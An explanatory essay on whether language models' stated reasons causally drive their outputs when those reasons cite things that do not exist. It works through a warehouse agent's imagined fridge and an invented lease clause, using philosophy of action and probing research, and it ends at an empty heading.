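# Whether a Language Model's Stated Reasons Cause Its Outputs When the Facts They Cite Do Not Exist

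## Background: false reasons and reasons that do no work

Language models often give reasons for their answers, citing a document, a search result, or a fact about the user's situation. A *stated reason* is a sentence in which a model gives a consideration for its answer or action, before or after producing it. A stated reason can fail because the thing it cites doesn't exist or because the sentence played no part in producing the answer. These failures are independent, and a case from 2026 helps distinguish them.

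Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave business tasks to an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through tools. The agent worked in Odoo, a program companies use to record their sales, stock and staff, which the researchers had filled with a fictional company's data. Its only tool was a command line, where it wrote and ran its own scripts. The researchers tested it with two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task was to scrap some faulty LED boards with condensation damage. The agent wrote that boards with water damage must be in a fridge, but the company had no fridge, and the boards were in the warehouse with all the other stock. The agent queried a fridge location, got no results, and concluded that the boards had already gone to waste.

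Four things in this episode need separate names. The *sentence* is what the agent wrote about the fridge. The *internal state* is the pattern of numerical activations in the network while it processes text. The sentence and the internal state can each have *content*, a claim about how things are, which can be false. Here the content is that the boards are in a fridge. The *circumstance* is the state of the world, or of the model's input and tools, that the content is about. Here it was a stock database that listed the boards as being in the warehouse.

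A nonexistent fridge cannot have caused the agent to look for it, but the sentence about the fridge or the model's internal state could have, since both existed whether or not their content was true. Philosophers have long discussed the same point about people who act on false beliefs. The actual lack of a fridge location in the database affected the model later, when the query returned an empty result that the model then read. So a false claim probably steered the query, and the true finding that there were no boards in any fridge probably led to a second false claim.

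The fridge sentence probably caused the query, but the case doesn't prove it. Ivanov and colleagues only observed the run and didn't delete the sentence and let the agent continue without it. An earlier internal state might have produced both the sentence and the query, in which case the sentence had no effect.

### How a model writes, and what it reads

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe generation as the repeated application of one function. Let S₀ be the user's input and M the model. At each step M takes in the whole sequence so far and puts out one more token, which joins the end of the sequence:

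Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The sign ⊕ means joining end to end. In each step, the text passes through many layers of simple units, and training has set the strength of the connections between them. A mechanism called attention gives some parts of the input more weight than others (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts).

Only the tokens carry information from one step to the next. Working systems also cache earlier calculations to save time, but the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Earlier text can influence later text because it stays in the input. Once "fridge" was in the sequence, it was part of the input for every token that followed, including the tokens of the query. Whether a word in the input changes the output depends on what the network does with it.

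Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The board would hold results but omit most of the working, and the person might write in a private code. In their numerical example, a program could compute the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads back. The page would show 52 while the calculation used 42. This thought experiment does not establish that models use ordinary English in this way, but it does show that a written line can differ in content from the internal state behind it, even when the result could not be reached without that line.

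Many current models write a long text, called the *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that ends up ground and drowned. A model with a trace considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it answered "coffee bean". A model without one answered "sugar cube" and then listed three reasons. Those reasons are a *post-hoc explanation*. The written reasons came too late to affect the answer, but an internal state with much the same content could still have helped produce it.

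Users do not always see the trace. OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models* says that reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, although they take up space in the model's context. A companion guide, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, says that users get a summary. Someone who reads the summary is judging a separate text, which may have errors of its own.

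Documents and tool results also reach the model as tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes a request with a tool's name and arguments, the developer's application runs the operation, and the output goes back to the model with the next request. The model receives a description of the tool and the result, but never the tool's code. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model calls one tool to get the user's location, receives "San Francisco, CA", calls another to get the weather there, and reports 59°F "based on your current location". If the first tool had returned the wrong city, that reason would have matched the model's input but been false.

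One sentence about a tool can also contain several claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that "about the deadline" describes them correctly.

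### Hallucination and unfaithfulness

A *hallucination* is a statement by a model that is unsupported by its input or by the facts. These two standards can disagree. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer would be a hallucination if the user wanted a summary of the passage, but not if they wanted facts about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the term to specify what counts as true for the task, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict.

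One of their examples closely resembles the fridge case. An agent instructed to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" tries to click a Submit button that is not there. The instruction is the obvious source of the false button, whereas Ivanov and colleagues found nothing in their system to suggest a fridge. Liu and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from planning errors, where the model understands the situation correctly but chooses a bad action.

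*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason correctly reports what produced the output. An unfaithful reason misreports that process but may still be factually correct. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) treat checking an explanation's claims and testing its causal role as separate tasks.

Terms in the field do not always follow this division. *HAD* (2025) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for output that conflicts with its input or with itself, regardless of the process that produced it. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) counts an explanation as hallucinated when it scores high on plausibility and low on faithfulness to the underlying computation, so an entirely true reason could be a hallucination. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods and "faithfulness" for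 whether the stated reasoning is causally responsible for the output. This usage is clearer because it separates the two problems.

### Four combinations

A reason is *operative* if its content makes a causal difference to the output, whether or not the reason is true. Roughly, changing only that content would change what the model does. An operative reason can still be an incomplete report, since the model may have left out other causes. The table uses invented variations on the warehouse task, in which the agent writes where the boards are and then writes a script to find them.

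| | Operative: the script takes its location from the stated reason | Not operative: the script searches every location, whatever the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| **True:** "The boards are in the warehouse." | The agent searches the warehouse and finds the boards. | The agent finds the boards, and would have found them without the sentence. |
| **False:** "The boards are in a fridge." | The agent searches for a fridge and finds nothing. | The agent finds the boards in the warehouse in spite of the sentence. |

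Reading the trace does not show whether the stated reason is true or whether it caused the output. Someone has to check the database to find out whether it is true, because the warehouse sentence and the fridge sentence are worded with equal confidence. Traces may even make the problem worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that false content looks more credible inside well-structured reasoning.

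Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify which sentences in a reasoning trace caused later ones. They used 30 traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for grade-school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version differed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the original. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause. The participants picked the cause 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was the cause only 40% of the time.

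One item concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave the same figure did not change the meaning of what the model wrote, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The problem itself also stated the figure, so the model could still read it there. The deletion therefore shows that the earlier sentence was dispensable, but not that its content was. The test also measured effects on a later sentence of the trace, not on the final answer. Even so, near-chance scores on such easy material mean that a reader's impression of a trace is poor evidence of which sentences had an effect.

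Someone who wants to correct the model needs to know whether its stated reason is false and whether that reason caused the output. If both are true, supplying the fact should help. An agent told that the boards are in the warehouse should then query the warehouse. Correction is harder once the model has built on the false reason. Yu and colleagues describe a trace that gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and then uses the wrong value in later products. Replacing only the final number would leave the faulty derivation in place. Similarly, once the warehouse agent has written that the boards are gone, correcting it about the fridge leaves a second false claim to undo. The survey also cautions that a model can accept a valid correction to one step and still reach the wrong outcome.

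When the reason is false and not operative, correcting it fixes the written reasoning but doesn't change the output. In another trace from the survey, which comes close to this case, the model correctly works out which pairs of clues determine a two-digit number, wrongly adds another pair, and never uses that mistake again. It then selects an option that contradicts its earlier, correct results. Correcting the mistaken step would not repair the answer; the chosen option needs to be checked against the reasoning. Yu and colleagues traced dependence through the written steps in both traces, and they accept that a causal claim would require changing a step and observing the answer. A false sentence that has had no effect so far is still worth removing, because it stays in the sequence and a later step may use it.

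When a stated reason is true and helped cause the output, the reason does not need correcting. If the output is still wrong, the error is elsewhere. For example, the warehouse agent's search correctly returned no results, but the agent wrongly concluded from this that the boards were gone.

True reasons that have no effect on the output are the hardest to catch, because they pass a fact-check. Another task from Ivanov and colleagues required the agent to order only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent's script ignored that field and accepted vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". Suppose the agent had defended one of its orders by saying, correctly, that the vendor was American. Confirming that statement would not change the script, which would still accept a Canadian company with "Northern" in its name.

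## The content of a representation and the circumstance it is about

In 1911 the philosopher Franz Brentano compared thinking with ordinary relations. One house can be larger than another only if both houses exist. When someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist, but the object of the thought "need not exist at all". Brentano suggested the word "quasi-relational" for thinking because it still resembles a relation between a thinker and a thing.

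This was a change from Brentano's view in 1874, when he wrote that every mental act involves the "intentional inexistence" of an object. Many later readers took him to be explaining how people can think about unicorns. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, points out that "inexistence" meant existence *in* the mental act, not nonexistence. In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane criticises a version of the misreading in which Brentano invented mental objects to give thoughts about unicorns something to be about.

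A thought about something that doesn't exist isn't about a mental stand-in for it. A person who searches for a unicorn isn't searching for an idea of a unicorn, which they already have. Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's, wrote that the god Jupiter exists neither in the mind nor outside it. Similarly, when a model cites a nonexistent document, there is only a sentence, and perhaps an internal state, with the content that such a document exists. The network doesn't contain another document for the sentence to be about.

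### Content and target

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) begins by asking what makes a representation wrong. He imagines a chess program looking ahead along a line of moves. It needs a description of the position at the end of the line, but it builds a description of a different position, which is a stalemate. The program therefore treats the line as leading to stalemate and rejects the move it was evaluating. In Cummins's terms, the description's *content* is the position it fits, and its *target* is the position the program needed to describe. He defines error as a mismatch between the two.

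That line did not end in stalemate. As with the warehouse agent's fridge, only the representation could have had an effect, and here the representation of the stalemate was a data structure in the program's memory.

A representation's target depends on what it is used for on a given occasion. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program treats whatever is in it as the current position, whether or not it matches the board. The same description can therefore be correct in one variable and an error in another. Cummins gives the example of a dog that expects food whenever a bell rings. If the bell produces a representation of food, it is not an error in the part of the dog's mind that represents what is coming next, but it is an error in the part that represents the current sound.

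Error in this sense differs from falsehood. Cummins describes a student who should have learned that people recognise letters more easily in words and pronounceable non-words than alone. The student remembers only the part about words and, when an exam asks for the best description of the effect, picks the option that mentions only words. That option is true, but it is the wrong answer because it leaves out pronounceable non-words. Conversely, a proof by contradiction starts from a false supposition, and making that supposition is not an error.

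Suppose a user gives a model a lease with twelve clauses, none of which mentions subletting, and asks whether the tenant may sublet. The model replies, "Yes, because clause 14 permits it." The content of this stated reason is that the lease has a clause 14 that permits subletting. The target is whatever the lease provides about subletting, because the user asked about that. The circumstance is the lease as it actually is. The stated reason is therefore about a real document, even though it cites a clause that does not exist, and it can be checked against the lease.

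The analysis also applies when a document is missing. Suppose the user forgot to attach the lease and the model still replies that "the attached lease" permits subletting. The content is that the input includes a lease that permits subletting, while the circumstance is an input with no lease. If the model instead correctly quotes a clause from last year's lease, the error is that the user asked about a different document.

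*More about Error*, the next chapter of Cummins's book, treats accuracy as a matter of degree and distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness. If clause 4 of the lease did permit subletting and the model wrote "clause 14", the error would be small and the answer would still be right. But the same error would be serious for a tenant who had to quote the clause to a landlord.

The chapter also describes *forced errors*, which are unavoidable because the available scheme cannot represent the target. For example, three colours aren't enough to represent every possible set of territorial boundaries. A form that requires a clause number and has no option for "none" would force an error about the twelve-clause lease, since any number the model entered would be wrong.

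Cummins points out that when the chess program stores its description in CURRENT_POSITION, the result has the content *that the current position is such-and-such*, though no data structure in the program states this. The description gives only an arrangement of pieces, and its place in the program contributes the rest. Similarly, an agent that typed "14" into a form's field for the permitting clause would have committed itself to much the same claim as if it had written a sentence saying that clause 14 permits the action. So a model may have taken clause 14 to permit something even if it never wrote a sentence saying so.

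### What Othello's reason was

In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the case to distinguish three kinds of reason. A *normative* reason counts in favour of an act, and Othello has none, even if infidelity could count in favour of murder. A *motivating* reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts, which for Othello is Desdemona's supposed infidelity. An *explanatory* reason explains why someone acted, which in this case is the fact that Othello *believes* she was unfaithful.

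Philosophers disagree about what Othello's motivating reason was, because Desdemona was never unfaithful. The word "belief" obscures this dispute because it is ambiguous. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, points out that "Othello's belief" can mean either his believing something or the thing he believes. His believing that Desdemona was unfaithful is a fact about him, but what he believes is a false claim about her.

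*Psychologism* is the view that motivating reasons are states of mind. In Donald Davidson's influential 1963 version, a reason is a pair of states, roughly a desire and a belief, that together cause the act. The view has an advantage in cases of false belief, because Othello's state of believing exists and can cause something even though what he believes is false. It also explains why Desdemona's conduct, real or imagined, could motivate Othello only if he had some awareness of it.

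Alvarez replies that this awareness is a condition for acting on a reason, not the reason itself. Similarly, a shopper must have money to pay, but pays with the money, not with the fact of having it. Alvarez also describes giving money to a cousin who claims to need it for rent but in fact wants a plasma television. On learning the truth, she would discover that something she had acted on was not so. That would be the cousin's need and not her belief in it, since she did have the belief. Psychologism wrongly identifies what she acted on with the belief.

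Jonathan Dancy objects that psychologism makes it impossible to act for a good reason. He argues that a motivating reason must be the kind of thing that could also count in favour of the act. A friend's being in danger can count in favour of helping, but a mental state cannot. Defenders can answer that the reason is the *fact* that the person believes something. Such facts are sometimes reasons. The fact that a man is convinced the security services are pursuing him may be a good reason for him to see a doctor. But most people reason about the world and only occasionally about their own beliefs. In 2008 Alvarez described opponents of psychologism, including herself, as the minority, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes psychologism as the minority view.

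Dancy himself thinks Othello's reason was what he believed, that Desdemona had been unfaithful. The main attraction of this view is that it treats true and false beliefs alike. If she had been unfaithful, Othello would have reasoned from the same premise to the same act, so it seems odd for his reason to be of a different kind in that case. The difficulty is that anyone who states the view in full, as in "His reason was that she had been unfaithful, but she hadn't been", seems to assert something and then take it back. The philosopher Peter Unger thought sentences of this form were inconsistent.

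Alvarez agrees with Dancy that people act on what they believe, but she denies that a false belief can be a reason. She calls it an *apparent reason*, which can move someone to act but is no more a reason than a fake Vermeer is a Vermeer. Her view removes the contradiction, but it treats people who seem equally rational differently. Two people order gin and tonic, and the bartender hands one of them gin and the other petrol. Both reach for their glasses because each believes that the glass contains gin. On Alvarez's view, only the person with the gin acts for a reason. She can reply that rational action requires only a real or apparent reason that would favour the act if it were true, but critics see no point in a distinction that makes no difference to how either person thinks or acts.

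The three views lead to different conclusions about the lease. The table covers the case where the model did take clause 14 to permit subletting and this led to its answer.

| View | The reason for answering yes | "It answered yes because clause 14 permits it" |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologism | The model's taking clause 14 to permit subletting | Acceptable only as shorthand for "because it took clause 14 to permit it" |
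| Dancy in 2000 | That clause 14 permits subletting, which is false | Can be a true explanation, although there is no clause 14 |
| Alvarez | No reason, only the apparent reason that clause 14 permits subletting | False, because there is no clause 14 |

Dancy no longer claims that a falsehood can itself explain an act. He now holds that the fact that the agent acted for that reason explains the act. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is about which feature of reasons matters most. A false claim can be a reason if reasons are essentially premises that someone can reason from, but not if they are essentially things that explain or justify. The term "operative reason" uses the premise sense, since an operative reason may be false. Alvarez would call a false one an "operative apparent reason", but the experiments that look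 for it would be the same.

### Why "because it took clause 14 to permit it" can be true

In ordinary English, "A because B" implies that both A and B are true. "She left because the concert had finished" is false if the band was still playing. "She left because she believed that the concert had finished" can be true either way, since the part after "because" is now about what she believed. Alvarez calls this a psychological explanation.

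"It answered yes because it took clause 14 to permit subletting" has the same form. The sentence doesn't imply that clause 14 exists, so the clause's absence doesn't count against it. It does imply that the model was in some state that represented clause 14 as permitting subletting, and that this state helped produce the answer. Checking the lease can't settle either claim. Whether language models have states of that kind is a further question.

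The choice of verb also affects what a listener infers. "Because it knew that clause 14 permits it" implies that the clause exists, while "because it believed" tends to suggest that the belief was false or doubtful, even when the speaker means to leave the matter open. A person describing a model's behaviour before anyone has checked the lease should therefore probably say that no one has checked it.

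### Having a reason and acting for it

A true consideration can support an act without being why someone did it. Alvarez gives the example of Albert, who claims that he went to the library to borrow a book but went because Helen was there. Even if he did need the book, that was not why he went. Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason and perform the act it supports without acting for that reason. Justifying the act therefore doesn't show that the person acted because of the reason, and Davidson took this "because" to be causal.

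Davidson's argument was influential because many of his contemporaries believed the opposite. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson challenged them to explain how one reason among several can be the one a person acted on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, his answer was that only causation can distinguish that reason from the others. For example, Albert's need for a book and his interest in Helen are both reasons for him to go to the library. If only his interest in Helen caused him to go, that was the reason he acted on.

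*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that, to explain why Albert acted on one reason and not the other, a causal theory also has to suppose that one moved him more strongly. A philosopher who denies that reasons are causes can use the same idea of strength, so Davidson's example doesn't favour the causal theory. This may weaken the general case for a causal theory of human reasons, but it matters less for testing a stated reason. If Albert's interest in Helen was the stronger motive, he would presumably have stayed at home on a day when she was away, and an experiment can look for that kind of difference.

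Similarly, the fact that one of the warehouse company's vendors was American could justify an order, but a script that ignored the country field didn't place the order for that reason.

Causing an act isn't enough to make something the reason for it, either. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of notes on the essay, points out that Davidson gave only necessary conditions for acting on a reason. He later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man *for* that reason. A reason has to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could fully spell out what that way is.

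A stated reason could likewise affect an answer without its content mattering. Suppose the sentence saying that clause 14 permits subletting makes a reasoning trace just long enough to reach a limit, and the system then returns a default answer of yes. Deleting the sentence would change the answer, but replacing it with a sentence of equal length about the weather would not.

### Whether content does any causal work

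Fred Dretske illustrates this problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sound breaks the glass, which would have shattered even if her words had meant something else or nothing at all. Dretske worried that mental states might likewise have both meaning and effects without the meaning contributing anything to the effects.

The worry arises because a representation has both a *vehicle*, which Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes as a physical structure with causal powers, and the content it carries. In an adding machine, one physical state stands for 2, another for 3, and together they cause a state that stands for 5. An engineer could explain every step by describing the physical states alone. We need the numbers to explain why the machine is useful and why we call it an adder, but they don't cause any of its steps. Dretske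 asked how content can have a causal role, or in his phrase, how it "gets its hands on the steering wheel".

The problem is harder because what a state is about seems to depend on its history and surroundings, while its effects depend on its physical make-up here and now. The essay *It Is What You Think* traces part of the worry to the idea that causes must act locally. Two physically identical states with different histories could then differ in content but produce exactly the same movements.

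Dretske answered by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician who connected the button to the bell is a structuring cause, because the wiring explains why a press leads to a ring at all. Dretske proposed that content is a structuring cause. On his account, an internal state comes to control a movement through learning, because of what the state indicated in the past.

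A jay that has been sick after eating monarch butterflies shows how this would work. Some state in its brain was active when monarchs were present, and learning connected that state to avoidance because it occurred with monarchs. Later the jay sees a viceroy, a different species that looks much the same. The state becomes active and the jay flies off. The state's content is false this time, and there is no monarch present to cause the avoidance. On this account, a false representation can still cause behavior because it was correct on earlier occasions, as the jay's was when monarchs activated it.

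Critics objected that Dretske explained why states of a certain type produce movements of a certain type, but not what a state's meaning contributes on a particular occasion, such as when the jay sees this viceroy. Others argued that the facts that shape the wiring, such as how often the bird was sick, differ from the facts about what its states mean. The first objection seems right about the single occasion. Whether it damages Dretske's account depends on whether "why does this state make the bird flee?" is a fair question about meaning, and Dretske thought it was exactly the right one.

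Counterfactual accounts consider only the single occasion. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer, in *Mind Matters* (1987), asked whether the effect would have followed if the cause had lacked its content. The soprano's singing would have broken the glass whatever her words meant, so their meaning was irrelevant. The content of Othello's belief was relevant, because he wouldn't have killed Desdemona if he had believed her faithful. That content can be relevant even if there is a complete physical explanation of how his arm moved. *Functional Explanations* accepts that mental properties can have causal relevance "of a sort" on this approach.

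Opponents focus on the qualification "of a sort". Suppose the soprano's aria reaches its high note only on the word "love". If she had sung a word with another meaning, she would have sung a lower note and the glass would have survived. The meaning appears to pass the test, although it does nothing to break the glass. The obvious remedy is to keep the note and change the word, which is easy with a singer. But it may be impossible to change what a brain state means while keeping all of its physical features, because the meaning depends at least partly on them. Opponents conclude that the test never isolates the content. LePore and Loewer would answer that this standard is too strict, and that a property can matter without being separable from everything that underlies it.

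Noam Chomsky goes further and doubts that content has any place in the science of the mind. Egan quotes his view that talk of what an internal structure represents is only informal presentation, a convenient way to sort structures by their role in processing. She objects that a theory of the mind can't do without content entirely, because the capacities it is meant to explain, such as seeing what is where, are described in terms of content.

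An experiment on a stated reason can proceed without resolving this dispute. Suppose a model answers yes when its trace contains "clause 14 permits subletting", and still answers yes when "permits" is replaced with "allows" or "authorises", or when the sentence is translated into French. Suppose it answers no when "permits" is replaced with "forbids". Different vehicles with the same content then have the same effect, and a small change of wording that reverses the content reverses the answer. By contrast, any words the soprano sang at that pitch and volume would have the same effect. The model's answers would show that content makes a causal difference in the sense needed for an operative reason, provided that the experimenters had properly separated meaning from wording. They wouldn't show that content has any power beyond that of the vehicles.

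### What a missing document can explain

The absence of a subletting clause can help to explain the model's answer, but Clause 14 can't, because there is no such clause. If the lease had contained a subletting clause, the model might have quoted it instead of inventing one. "It made up a clause because the lease has none on subletting" satisfies the rule about "because", since it is true that the lease has none.

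People often explain things by absences, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can be a cause or can only appear in an explanation, since the drying of the plant's cells seems to be what kills it. It can also be unclear which absence to cite, because a lease that lacks a clause on subletting lacks one on volcanoes too. A reasonable way to choose is to ask which added clause would have changed the model's output, and one on volcanoes probably wouldn't have.

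An absence that explains what someone did is usually not their reason for doing it. Alvarez gives the example of a speaker who misses a talk because she forgot about it, but doesn't stay away *in light of* having forgotten. Similarly, the lack of a subletting clause in the lease may explain why the model invented one without being the model's reason for doing so. If the model had represented the lease as having no such clause and reasoned from that, it should have replied that the lease doesn't cover subletting.

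The warehouse agent received its empty search result as text, but nothing in the model's input stated that the lease didn't mention subletting. The model received twelve clauses about other things and a question that seemed to call for a clause in reply. If the omission helps explain the answer, it does so through the text that was there, including a question that may have made the model more likely to cite some clause than none. Adding a real subletting clause would test this explanation, as would telling the model that it may answer "the lease doesn't mention it".

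## Whether the distinction applies to language models

The explanation "It answered yes because it took clause 14 to permit subletting" can be true only if something in the model misrepresented the lease. The model's written output has content because people can read it, but it is less obvious that a pattern of activations has any. Activations that weren't about the lease could still produce a false statement about clause 14, and in that case no state of the model would have been wrong about the lease.

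### When an internal state is wrong about something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes tests for representation in language models, based on three conditions that many philosophers accept. It divides a model into an upstream part, which converts the input into a list of numbers called an activation vector, and a downstream part, which converts that vector into an output. The vectors represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, if the downstream part uses that information for its task, and if a vector could in principle misrepresent the property.

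For the lease, the property could be *which clause permits subletting*, with "none" as a possible value. This removes the apparent difficulty that no activation could have varied with clause 14 of a twelve-clause lease. Across many leases, a state could vary reliably with which clause permits subletting, and then take the value "14" for a lease where the correct value is "none".

Researchers check for information with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to predict the property from the activations alone. The quantity they want is the mutual information between the property Z and the activation vector h:

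I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a company's stock is equally likely to be in any of four places, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about its location. If the activations narrow this to two equally likely places, 1 bit remains, so the activations carry 1 bit of information about the location. A probe that predicts well on new inputs sets a lower limit on how much information the activations carry about the property.

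A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, Harding proposes altering the vector so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties predict almost the same as before. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits what it has lost. For example, a model that continues "the man with the children" might put 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it should put about 50% on each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" wouldn't show that the model had been using that information.

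She would test for misrepresentation by correcting the vector. She imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. An experimenter would change the vector until every plausible probe gave "noun" a higher probability, without changing other properties, and see whether BERT became more likely to accept the sentence. In the lease example, the same intervention would change the state from "14" to "none", and the model should then reply that the lease doesn't cover subletting.

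Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. If a model's activations carry no information about what each clause permits, its sentence about clause 14 is still false, but there is no wrong internal state to correct. The same hallucination could therefore come from a mistaken representation of the relevant part of the document or from no representation of it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) is more critical of the link between misrepresentation and failure. It points out that the same representation can lead to success in one algorithm and failure in another, and that a mostly inaccurate one can work well within a narrow task. Suppose the lease doesn't mention subletting but the local law allows it. A model that invents clause 14 would give the right answer for the wrong reason, and correcting its state might make the answer worse. Harding accepts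 that misrepresentation usually but not always harms performance, yet her test counts a state as wrong only if correcting it improves the output. A better test for a stated reason is whether the output changes in the direction that the content predicts, whether or not the new output is better.

Another objection in the same critique is that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes her account less general. She does this partly to avoid the question of how activations could be about the world and not just about text. That question hardly arises for the lease, because the lease is in the model's input. It is harder to answer for the warehouse agent's fridge, because the circumstance was the location of stock, which the agent could learn only by running queries. Some of the philosophers Harding discusses think that a model's states can be about such things only if its task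 involves the world. An agent that searches a company's records more plausibly has such a task than a model that only continues text.

No experiment can fully meet Harding's conditions, because they cover every plausible probe and every other property the same activations might encode. She presents the conditions as an ideal that real experiments approximate. Nobody has run these tests on the fridge or on anything like clause 14, so we still don't know whether a representation of the stock's location led to the query.

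### What a belief would require

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than Harding does. They look for an internal representation that marks sentences on any subject as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. A model can meet each of their four requirements to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the tags be mostly right on matters the model should know about. The requirement is relevant to false reasons because Herrmann and Levinstein want a method that can identify true beliefs before anyone uses it to look for false ones. People do something similar when they interpret a stranger whose language they don't speak. They start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and attribute mistakes only once they have some idea of what the words mean.

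A method can be accurate on its test sentences without detecting belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false sentences with high accuracy, using datasets that included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

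*Coherence* requires the tags to follow meaning and logic. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same tag. Coherence isn't enough either, because a tag for what most Westerners believe would be nearly as coherent. *Uniformity* requires one way of reading the tags to work across subjects, and some weak evidence suggests that language models don't meet this requirement. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

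The last requirement, *use*, matters most for stated reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the first because it is cheaper. Researchers then push the model's internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, and the model replies, "The second one, because it is cheaper." In this imagined result, a single altered state causes both the bad recommendation and the false reason.

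The model names the second record player before it writes its reason, so the written reason cannot have caused the choice. The same is true of "Yes, because clause 14 permits it", unless the model mentioned the clause in an earlier reasoning trace.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets all four requirements. If a model tracked the truth with different mechanisms for different subjects, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. A stated reason about subletting could be operative without one if the model had a representation of leases that worked only for that subject.

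### Doubts about knowledge and belief in chatbots

One common objection is that a language model can't know anything because, as Murray Shanahan put it in 2022, "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they track the truth about many things because doing so helps. Similarly, representing what leases say might make it easier for a model to predict text about them. This shows only that models could have such representations, which is enough to answer an objection that rules them out in advance.

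Another doubt is whether the words in a reasoning trace have their ordinary meanings. A model might use them as a private code, as in Levy and colleagues' thought experiment. A reader's interpretation of the trace would then be unreliable, but the model's internal states would still have their own content.

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, allows that chatbots have knowledge in a practical sense, since much of what they tell people is true and their answers would have been different if the facts had been different. He compares this with the knowledge in a text, such as a textbook, which has no beliefs although its author does. Broersen takes belief to involve committing to a claim despite uncertainty, and he doesn't find it easy to attribute either commitment or hesitation to a language model.

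His main claim is that chatbots don't base their conversational behavior on their knowledge. He calls this a disconnect and thinks it explains hallucinations. In his view, more data and training won't remove it, because the core training technique doesn't allow the connection to form. If he is right, it would be unsurprising for the warehouse agent to list the company's storage locations correctly when asked and then search a fridge anyway.

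This is partly an empirical question, because researchers can change what a model states as fact and observe what it does afterwards. If the disconnect between what a model states and what it does were complete, changing what it states as fact about ovens would not affect the recipes or code it writes.

### The case against dismissing mental language

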